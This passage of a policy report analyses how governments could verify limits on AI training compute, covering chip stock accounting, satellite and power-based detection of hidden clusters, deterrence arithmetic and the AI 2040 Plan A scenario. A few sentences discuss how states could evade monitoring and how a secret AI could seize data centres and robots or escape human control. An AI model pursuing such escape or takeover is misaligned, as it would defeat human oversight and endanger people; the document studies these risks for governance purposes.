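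Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because it expects them to make little difference to such a fast-growing stock. That is reasonable for studying the industry but not for finding a hidden cluster. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. If sales of computing capacity had always grown 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, chips more than three years old would make up about 6% of the total, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Without proof of destruction, a verifier cannot tell how many of those still work. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

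Even rough accounts can reveal a large gap. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At 2025 prices, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. The records do not show which buildings the servers went to.

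### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse here because both totals are close to 20 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, counting each chip as one. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly 25% of the world's computing capacity, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

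China's share suggests that the 20.2 million measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of it, or 5.5%, to China, and Epoch AI likewise estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. China's share of the number of chips would be much larger, since it relies more on weaker chips. It has about 18% of the world's chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs data.

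The gap between 5% and 10% is about a million H100-equivalents, and smuggling may explain most of it. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to nearly 9%.

The choice of unit affects inspections too. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so around 700 TPUv7s would match a cluster of 1,600 H100s.

In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had overstated the world's total stock by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say when they took their figures, which may therefore include this error. They think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly the size of Epoch's error.

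Both totals are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

### What a 1% error could hide

A 1% error in counting a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, or 125 times the number needed for a 10^25 FLOP run in 180 days. To rule out such a run by subtraction alone, a verifier could lose track of at most one chip in 12,500. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would require an error below one in 1,250, and a limit of 10^27 FLOP an error below one in 125. With a stock of 50 million, a 1% error would be 500,000 H100-equivalents.

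Most of the 200,000 chips behind a 1% error would probably be spread over thousands of owners and have innocent explanations, such as breakage, late paperwork or double counting. But the verifier could not rule out that 1,600 of them were in one building.

Some checks should start from one country's stock of chips rather than the world's. In a country with 100,000 chips and reliable import records, accounting could work well, because a 1% error is only 1,000 chips, too few for the 10^25 run in 180 days. Accounting works worst in the countries with the most chips. The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so a 1% error there would be about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

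Auditors could account for most of the world's AI compute by examining five companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, would take much more work to account for.

Koopmanschap and Barten use their figure of about a million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because it rests on their judgement that much of the untraced 4.5 million "can likely also be traced". It also assumes that chips with known owners can't be hidden, but a verifier who suspects a company of running a secret site also has to consider the chips that the company is known to own.

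### Where enforcement breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems: monitored facilities, new chips and hidden existing chips. For each, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a method stops working as the compute needed for a violation falls.

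The first two sub-problems have crude but reliable fallbacks. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production, because only a handful of factories can make them. Both fallbacks work whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. The third sub-problem, finding hidden clusters, has no such fallback, because inspectors cannot have the power cut off at a site they have not found. It therefore becomes harder as the threshold falls.

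The paper covers only technical feasibility, not whether states would agree to any of this or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those obstacles might stop a verifier well before the technical limits do.

### What inspectors can see from outside

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of three detection methods with the size of run each site could carry out at 40% of peak speed. The ratings are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

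| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Work in 180 days | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Share of a 20 million stock | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Satellite images | Effective | Effective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Aircraft and drones | Effective | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
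| Power monitoring | Effective | Partly effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |

They rate all three methods as partly effective against deliberate concealment at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at the smaller sizes. They think a site of that size would be hard to hide, but do not think inspectors could rule one out with full confidence.

Inspectors find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers looks odd.

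A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Photographs from aircraft show more detail but only the outside of the building, and the state under inspection can refuse to allow the flights.

A single small study supports the 10-megawatt limit. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. But the sample included only four below that size, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A method that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time, so the sample is too small to show that satellites cannot find small sites.

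The program could also miss some large sites despite its perfect score on them. If a test included 30 large sites and the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. A search of a whole country would produce false alarms too. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, someone would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms for every million buildings it checked.

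Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their study does not establish the smallest site anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. The study also provides little evidence about hidden sites, since its sample consisted of data centres researchers already knew about.

Inspectors can use power monitoring to look for buildings that draw a large, steady load. A utility can easily notice a 10-megawatt load, but many other buildings have one like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which they think is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the US government has identified 137 mining sites in the US alone. Inspectors could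 plausibly check a list of that length. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

Power data are most useful in combination with images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill, and images may show unusual cooling where the bill is ordinary. Vibration or noise sensors could help confirm a suspected site, including an underground one, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for searching a country.

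A fixed detection limit in megawatts also allows more hidden compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. A search that finds every site above 10 megawatts would miss sites with up to 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent of up to 20,000 H100s if the chips were twice as efficient.

### What people can reveal

An employee can report a site that is too small for any satellite to find, but a small site has few employees. Suppose each person who knows about a secret cluster independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report within a year is then about 10% if ten people know, 63% if 100 know, and 95% if 300 know.

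The same arithmetic shows how much a verifier can learn from receiving no reports. If it initially puts the chance that a state has a secret site with 100 staff at 20%, a year without reports should lower that to about 8%. If the site would have only ten staff, the chance falls only to 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and a state's most loyal employees might be far less likely to report anything.

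Inspectors can also interview people who have not come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between accounts could reveal a violation, and that better lie-detection technology might help, though governments could abuse it. Interviews are simple and have precedents in arms control. How well they work depends on whether those involved can lie without getting caught, which nobody can measure in advance.

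Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer networks without the other state's permission. But a third country may have no way to check what an agency reports. This is a particular problem for an upper bound, because an agency can show photographs of a secret cluster it has found, but if it finds none, others have to trust that it looked hard enough.

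### New chips and old ones

Tracking a chip from the day it is made is much easier than finding it years later. Epoch AI notes that the supply chain depends on TSMC, three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each one through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored facility. If a chip went missing on the way, the inspectors would know its serial number and who had it last.

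No such chain of records is available for existing chips. Many chips reached their owners through server makers and distributors, and some owners have resold theirs. A verifier would have to reconstruct several years of sales from the files of companies that had no reason to keep records for this purpose.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if new chips cannot escape monitoring, a verifier needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock cannot grow and should shrink, because chips wear out and the owner cannot replace them. If chips last three to six years, most of those hidden at the start would stop working within the agreement's first ten years.

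The argument is sound, but it needs production tracking to be almost perfect. If factories made ten million chips a year, losing track of one in 6,250 would be enough to supply a new 1,600-chip cluster every year. Tracking would also have to cover China's factories. Epoch AI says Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 and come from a separate manufacturing chain, so inspectors at TSMC would never see them. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly, though secrecy would be easier if a violation needed only older, simpler chips.

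One search is also enough only if the threshold stays the same. Suppose inspectors establish at the start that no hidden cluster has 16,000 H100s, the number needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 180 days. If the compute needed for a given model keeps falling threefold each year, about 1,800 H100s could train an equally capable model two years later. The first search would not have ruled out clusters that small, so inspectors would have to search again, or make the first search thorough enough for the lowest threshold the agreement might ever adopt.

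Delay makes the first search harder. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, inspectors would have another 30 million to trace. A registry of new chips would reduce that work even if it started years before any treaty.

### Several layers together

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about verification as a whole. They conclude from a literature review and 18 expert interviews that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They treat satellite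 images and public information only as supplements because they are less robust.

The benefit of combining detection methods depends on how independent their failures are. If three methods each had a 30% chance of missing a hidden cluster, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the same cause defeated all of them, that chance could be as high as 30%. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone at the site is loyal. Production accounting and satellite searches are more independent of each other, because an error in sales records does not make a building harder to see.

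Combining different kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities further. Suppose production accounts show that at most 200,000 chips are missing, and a reliable satellite search finds no hidden site with more than 10,000. Anyone hiding all 200,000 would need at least 20 sites. If 15 people knew about each site, 300 people would know in total, and on the earlier assumptions the chance of a report within a year would be 95%. A single site with 1,600 chips and 15 staff would be too small for the satellite search to find and well within the accounting error, and the chance of a report would be only 14%. The combined evidence could therefore give good assurance against a large secret programme but much less against a single 10^25 FLOP run.

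The technical layers cannot detect undeclared clusters, so they help less with this search than with monitoring known data centres. But they can make production accounting more accurate by confirming that declared chips exist and are where their owners say.

Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Chip designers would need to develop security features that rival states could inspect and trust, and build them into leading chips. Engineers would have to design the interception devices, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, or find suitable existing ones. States would also need small computing clusters that both sides can guard, for analysing the results in confidence. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and for outside teams to try to break each system before anyone relies on it.

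The whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation, could offer some assurance early on, and are the layers most likely to find a hidden cluster. But the paper's short list of research priorities includes none for them, partly because the research was unclassified. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly find that existing proposals focus more on monitored facilities than on finding hidden ones. But they do not recommend that researchers switch to detection, because progress may be harder there than on tracking new chips or monitoring known sites.

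## How much hidden compute an agreement can tolerate

Inspectors cannot prove that a large country has no hidden chips, so nobody could verify an agreement that demanded such proof. Drafters can instead specify how large a violation the verifier must catch, with what probability, and how soon. For example, a treaty might require a 90% chance of finding any hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s within 90 days of when it starts running.

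### Size, probability and time

Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described effective verification in similar terms. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) quotes him as saying that if the other side broke a treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, a violation must be detected if it is large enough to matter militarily, and the deadline for detecting it depends on how long a response takes. Nitze gave no figure for the probability of detection.

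To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors must find a hidden cluster well before its run ends. At 40% of peak speed, 16,000 H100s take about 180 days to do 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier needs 60 days to confirm a suspicion and governments need 30 days to act on it, inspectors must find the cluster within its first 90 days. Even if they have a 50% chance of finding such a cluster in any given year, their chance of finding it in time is only 16%.

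A smaller cluster gives inspectors more time to find it. A cluster of 4,000 H100s would take two years to do the same run, so with the same yearly chance of detection, inspectors would have about a 70% chance of finding it in time. But small sites are harder to find. If the yearly chance fell to 10%, the chance of finding the cluster in time would be 17%, about the same as for the larger one. A cheat will choose whichever size is least likely to be caught, so the drafter should test a standard against several sizes.

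Inspectors would have to find a very large hidden cluster before a run starts, while its owner is still collecting the chips or constructing the building. A cluster of 300,000 H100s, for example, could do 10^26 FLOP in under ten days, which leaves no time to investigate and respond.

### Why better monitoring may not settle the argument

Technical evidence alone cannot determine the three numbers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the nuclear test ban negotiations in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected a government's judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground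 tests.

Daley expects a similar dispute over compute limits. Evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because detection methods have known limits and evasion has costs. Politicians still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some will use genuine uncertainty to block an agreement. In the test-ban debate, they disagreed about explosions in large underground cavities, which muffle the seismic signal. The technique was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with a hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s, since nobody can rule one out.

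Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records of chip use may reveal when a company runs its experiments or how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, and better analysis can reveal more secrets from the same records. A state that fears exposing these secrets will restrict access. The other side is then less certain of compliance, and its domestic critics demand a higher standard, which requires more access.

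This argument is more persuasive for some kinds of evidence than others. A count of chips leaving a factory reveals much less about a company's research than a log of its workloads. Daley also assumes that both states already want some restraint, and does not claim that monitoring could make them want it.

As a partial remedy, Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams run the tests, and publish the uncertainty in the results. Critics would then find it harder to raise a new technical objection each time a deal came close. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks AI negotiators would need to work much faster.

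### The 1.5% that Plan A would miss

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, explicitly tolerates some hidden compute. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, which later proposed the compute disclosures described above, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's premise is that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

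The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains its verification in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Most chips are easy to find because they sit in enormous data centres, and investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Public sources place only about 15% of the world's stock in known buildings.

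With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is still 300,000. One actor running them all together at 40% of peak speed could do about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days. It would reach 10^27 FLOP, the most permissive prohibition in the proposals compared earlier, in about 96 days, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours. A hidden stock of this size is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than twice as large.

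The amount of hidden compute that 1.5% represents depends on which chips the total includes. Alexander applies 98.5% sometimes to all existing chips and sometimes to China's chips. If China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is only 42,000, which could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. A treaty that specifies "1.5%" without naming the total could therefore be off by a factor of seven.

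According to the project's own analysis of covert projects, quoted in the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% range, so if the remaining probability is split evenly, there is a one-in-ten chance that the diverted share would exceed 1.4%. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

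The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. The number is so large because the scenario places the deal several years from now, and the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029.

### Why the authors expect hidden projects to fall behind

Plan A's verification would fail by the standard of a fixed limit on training runs. The plan instead relies on assurance that hidden compute is small compared with the compute that others are openly using, which could be called a relative bound. If the declared stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year, a hidden stock that stays at 300,000 falls from 1.5% of the declared stock to 0.05% after five years. The hidden chips can do as much work as before, but they matter less in a race with everyone else.

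In a discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the compute slows an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI, by a factor of six (80% range 3.5 to 8).

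These estimates help answer a reader's question about why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what looked like one year of work. If every further tenfold cut in compute has the same effect, a project with 30 times less compute would go about 14 times slower and need about 14 years to match one year of the leading companies' progress. This roughly matches Alexander's report that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. But at the lower end of the range, it would go only six times slower, so a project that started in 2030 could finish in 2036, well before the plan's target date of 2040.

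The slowdown also depends on keeping better algorithms away from the covert project. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so the covert project could read it. Plan A would therefore have regulators slow the development of better algorithms, so that legal AI improves mainly through more computing power, which the covert project cannot copy. Regulators would also monitor how people use the most capable legal models, to stop the covert project from using them for AI research.

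### Why hidden chips matter more after a halt

A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could matter little while legal AI keeps advancing, but a lot if legal AI has stopped advancing. Suppose the best legal model at the start of an agreement took 10^28 FLOP to train. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so a covert project would need about eight years to match it. If the project found training methods ten times as efficient, it would need less than ten months.

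If everyone else had stopped, the covert project would be close to having the most capable model in the world. If legal developers had instead tripled the effective compute behind their best model every year, counting both hardware and better methods, that total would reach 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP after five years. A year's work by the covert project, with its methods ten times as efficient, would amount to about 0.5% of that.

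A member of the AI Futures Project made this argument in the discussion of *AI 2040*, replying to a reader who wanted governments to destroy chip factories and many existing chips. The member imagined a world in 2040 where talks about restarting AI have dragged on for years, while a covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The member was not sure that this made Plan A better, and thought dismantling the supply chain might be just as good.

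The reader had several good answers. Chips probably wear out after about five years, and a covert project could not replace them if the factories were gone. In that case, 100,000 H100s could do at most about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in their lifetime, and storing some of them would spread the work over more years without increasing the total. The reader also put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project above 70%. A secret AI would also have less to seize in a world with little computing power and few robots than under Plan A, where it could take over some of the enormous legal data centres and use robots the legal economy had already built.

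The main drawback of a relative bound is that growth in legal compute makes hidden chips less important but also increases what a state could do if it openly abandoned the agreement. According to the AI Futures Project, the researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". If the legal stock were 640 million H100-equivalents, a state that controlled half of it could do 10^28 FLOP in less than a day. A drafter who worries more about open withdrawal than about hidden clusters should therefore prefer a halt or a low cap.

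Plan A proposes pausing AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s until around 2040. The pause would remove some of the plan's protection, because a covert project could use those years to bring its best model up to the same level. The project would still have enough compute for far fewer copies, so its disadvantage would be more in the number of copies than in their ability.

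Relative bounds are also useless against some dangers. If the worry is that a rival will gain a military or economic lead, it makes sense to compare the rival's hidden compute with everyone else's. But if any AI above a certain ability could escape human control and cause a disaster, it hardly matters how many chips the compliant parties have, unless they could use them to contain it. That danger requires a fixed upper bound, and a better algorithm could make even a fixed bound too high. One of Plan A's critics argues that researchers will probably find a way to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Nobody in the discussion settled this disagreement, although the case for tolerating hundreds of thousands of hidden chips depends on who is right.

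### How sure the authors are

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then. Both estimates are judgements informed by a model, and the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty about the effect of less compute comes from not knowing how fast AI software is currently improving.

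A member of the project also said that by 2040 in the scenario, improved lie detectors and AI systems that can audit an organisation without revealing its secrets would make governments very confident that no covert project existed. In another comment, the project put the chance of getting such lie detectors, in a world that pauses AI at the level of top experts, at about two in three, so an agreement should not depend on them.

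If the 10% and 50% estimates are about right, negotiators should be careful about demanding stricter inspections. Suppose stricter inspections cut the chance of a successful covert project from 10% to 5%, but made the inspected state so resentful that the chance of the agreement collapsing rose from 50% to 60%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the stricter inspections would do more harm than good. But they could also make the agreement more stable by increasing trust, so negotiators would have to judge which effect was larger.

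### When the risk of discovery deters cheating

Verification can deter violations that it would not reliably catch. Mittelsteadt notes that even methods that fall short of Nitze's standard can reduce harm if potential cheats are unsure how likely they are to be caught. How much uncertainty it takes to deter them depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

Suppose a secret training project takes two years, and the verifier has three independent sources of evidence, such as informants, chip records and power data. Each has a 30% chance of exposing the project in a given year. The chance that none of them exposes it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, in one year and 12% over both years, so the chance of discovery is 88%.

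If discovery ends the project and brings a penalty, the cheat has a 12% chance of the gain and an 88% chance of the penalty. A cheat who weighs only these two outcomes will be deterred if 12% of the gain is less than 88% of the penalty, which means the gain is less than about 7.5 times the penalty. This is encouraging because no single source is especially good, but the result is fragile, as the table shows.

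| Situation | Chance of keeping the gain | Chance of the penalty | Deterrence works if the gain is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources, two-year project | 12% | 88% | 7.5 times the penalty |
| A one-in-five chance that the site's secrecy defeats every source | 29% | 71% | 2.4 times |
| All three sources always succeed or fail together | 49% | 51% | 1.04 times |
| Independent sources, but the project needs only 180 days | 59% | 88% | 1.5 times |
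| Independent sources, but governments always respond too late | 100% | 88% | 0.88 times |

In the second and third rows, the sources are correlated. For example, a site with its own generators and secretly made chips could evade both power monitoring and sales records. In the third row, three sources are no better than one, and a fourth that fails for the same reasons would not help.

The last two rows show the effect of delay. In the fourth row, discovery after 180 days still brings the penalty, but the cheat has already trained the model. In the fifth, governments always take too long to act, so the cheat gets the model even when inspectors discover the project on the first day. Daley makes the same point about a run that inspectors detect only after someone has trained and copied the model. Governments can delete one copy, but they may never know whether they have found every copy.

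A penalty also deters only if the cheat expects the other side to impose it. Plan A relies on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI data centres but would lose their own as a result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In a later comment, the essay's author adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous. A government with ambiguous evidence might well decide not to sacrifice its own data centres.

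If the cheat thinks the other side would carry out the threat only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls by 90%. In the example with three independent sources, deterrence would then work only if the gain were less than 0.75 times the full penalty, even if discovery still ended the project. A penalty one-fifth as large that the other side always imposed would deter twice as well. The best candidates for such a penalty are measures a government would be willing to use on incomplete evidence, such as the extra inspections and suspended market access that Daley suggests. One of Plan A's authors replied to the essay that even a deal with little structure would be significantly better than none, and invited suggestions for a better deal.

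An agreement also needs smaller penalties for smaller violations. Another critic of Plan A argues that states seldom break agreements openly and usually prefer quiet interference too minor to provoke retaliation. If the only penalty is destroying data centres, a state could hide a few thousand chips and reasonably expect no punishment.

Governments disagree about how much they would gain from a covert project, and some might see no gain. One participant in the Plan A discussion thought that if the United States and China were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal, neither would want a covert project. Another replied that governments that frightened would agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The second view seems safer for drafters, because a government can fear what its rival would build and still trust its own scientists to be careful.

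Deterrence is weakest when cheating could win a state a decisive advantage. If a state values winning at 100 times the penalty, the chance of discovery has to exceed 99% to deter it. The three independent sources in the example would need more than four years to reach that level, and the project takes two. A state that won a lasting military advantage might also escape the penalty, because nobody would be strong enough to impose it. Daley acknowledges that a leading state that expects such an advantage may not want to join a monitoring agreement. If it did join, its rivals could not rely on its fear of being caught and would need a physical limit on how many chips it could be hiding.

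## Changing a rule so that a weaker guarantee is enough

When inspectors cannot provide the upper bound a rule needs, its drafters can change the rule. They can raise the limit to a size that is hard to hide, restrict only new chips, monitor only named sites, require notice of large training runs instead of forbidding them, or offer chips and market access only to those who prove they comply. Each change gives up some protection. Nuclear negotiators have made similar trades since the 1950s, so there is some evidence of how such trades turn out.

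### Raise the limit to a size that is hard to hide

Raising the limit from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP increases the size of the smallest hidden cluster that could break the rule in 180 days from about 1,600 H100s to about 160,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide.

But a cheater could spread the chips over sixteen sites of 10,000 each, or run 40,000 H100s for two years, so the verifier still needs an accurate count of all chips. Those 40,000 chips are 0.2% of a total stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP and the same two-year allowance, the count would have to be a hundred times as accurate.

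The United States and the Soviet Union made this kind of trade in 1963, when their dispute over inspections led them to ban nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side checked the other with its own sensors and satellites, without inspectors (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). A weaker rule like this can last for decades, even after detection improves. Both countries went on testing underground, and their later treaties limited the size of those explosions. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force, although its sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

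A size limit on training runs is easier to evade than one on nuclear tests, because a developer can spread a training run, unlike an explosion, over two years and sixteen sites.

Raising the limit from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would also let developers reach a given capability considerably sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, developers restricted to 10^25 FLOP would need about four years to match what 10^27 FLOP can produce today. And a limit on training does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, notes that once such models exist, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters capable of running them.

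Power use, purchases or staff might expose a hidden cluster of the forbidden size. But the higher limit could also fail even if everyone obeyed it, if a legal model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous. Regulators would discover the danger only by testing legal models, so a drafter who raises the limit should also require tests of models below it.

### Restrict new chips and leave existing ones alone

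Under this change, every chip made after a certain date must go to a monitored data centre. The verifier has to follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre and be confident that there are no secret factories, but it does not have to find the chips that people already own.

SALT I, a 1972 US-Soviet arms agreement, took a similar approach. Both sides agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and used satellites to check. The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and stationed inspectors at factory gates. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

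Inspectors looking for banned missiles only had to examine objects big enough to hold one, but an AI chip fits in a backpack. Inspectors at a chip factory would therefore have to reconcile serial numbers, parts and shipments as well as watch the exits.

The value of factory monitoring for missiles is disputed. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) lists it among the measures that helped verify limits on mobile missiles under START, a 1991 treaty. But negotiators left it out of New START, the 2010 successor, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Factory monitoring should be more valuable for chips, because a few factories make nearly all of them and they are hard to find once they leave the factory.

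Exempting existing chips would remove a great deal of protection at first. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025. If the rule exempted those chips, Google could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 180 days without any new ones.

The failure of exempt chips over time only partly solves this problem. Suppose half of them fail every four years, so that the stock shrinks by about 16% a year. If better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve in a year, the effective compute of a hidden project using the old chips would still grow to about 2.5 times its previous level. The project would fall behind legal projects that receive new chips, but the rule would not keep it below a fixed level of capability.

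Exempting old chips also makes new ones harder to police. A working paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, warns that without an agreed starting count, later quantities could be very difficult to establish. An inspector who finds 2,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse needs to know whether they are old, and therefore legal. With the manufacturers' production records, the inspector could determine this from the serial numbers, so the rule should require manufacturers to hand over those records even for chips it does not restrict.

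With that information, a leak is easy to recognise, because any new chip found outside a monitored site is a violation. Nuclear treaties use similar side rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* gives the example of requiring all restricted forces to be kept at specified places. The verifier still has to find the stray item, but does not have to work out what its owner is doing with it.

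*The Closing Window* combines tracking new chips with moving all existing clusters above a certain size into monitored sites. Governments could start by tracking new chips, which is easier. This would not enforce a 10^25 limit, but it would stop the number of untracked chips from growing while governments decided whether to adopt one.

### Monitor named sites only

A treaty could list the world's 100 largest AI data centres and forbid certain training there. The verifier would need a complete account of the work done in those buildings, including on any undeclared chips, but could ignore all other sites. However, a developer could do the same training at an unlisted site without breaking the rule.

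The IAEA began in much this way. Its safeguards first covered only research and experimental reactors, then expanded during the 1960s to other declared facilities. Even under the comprehensive agreements of the 1970s, inspectors concentrated on declared sites.

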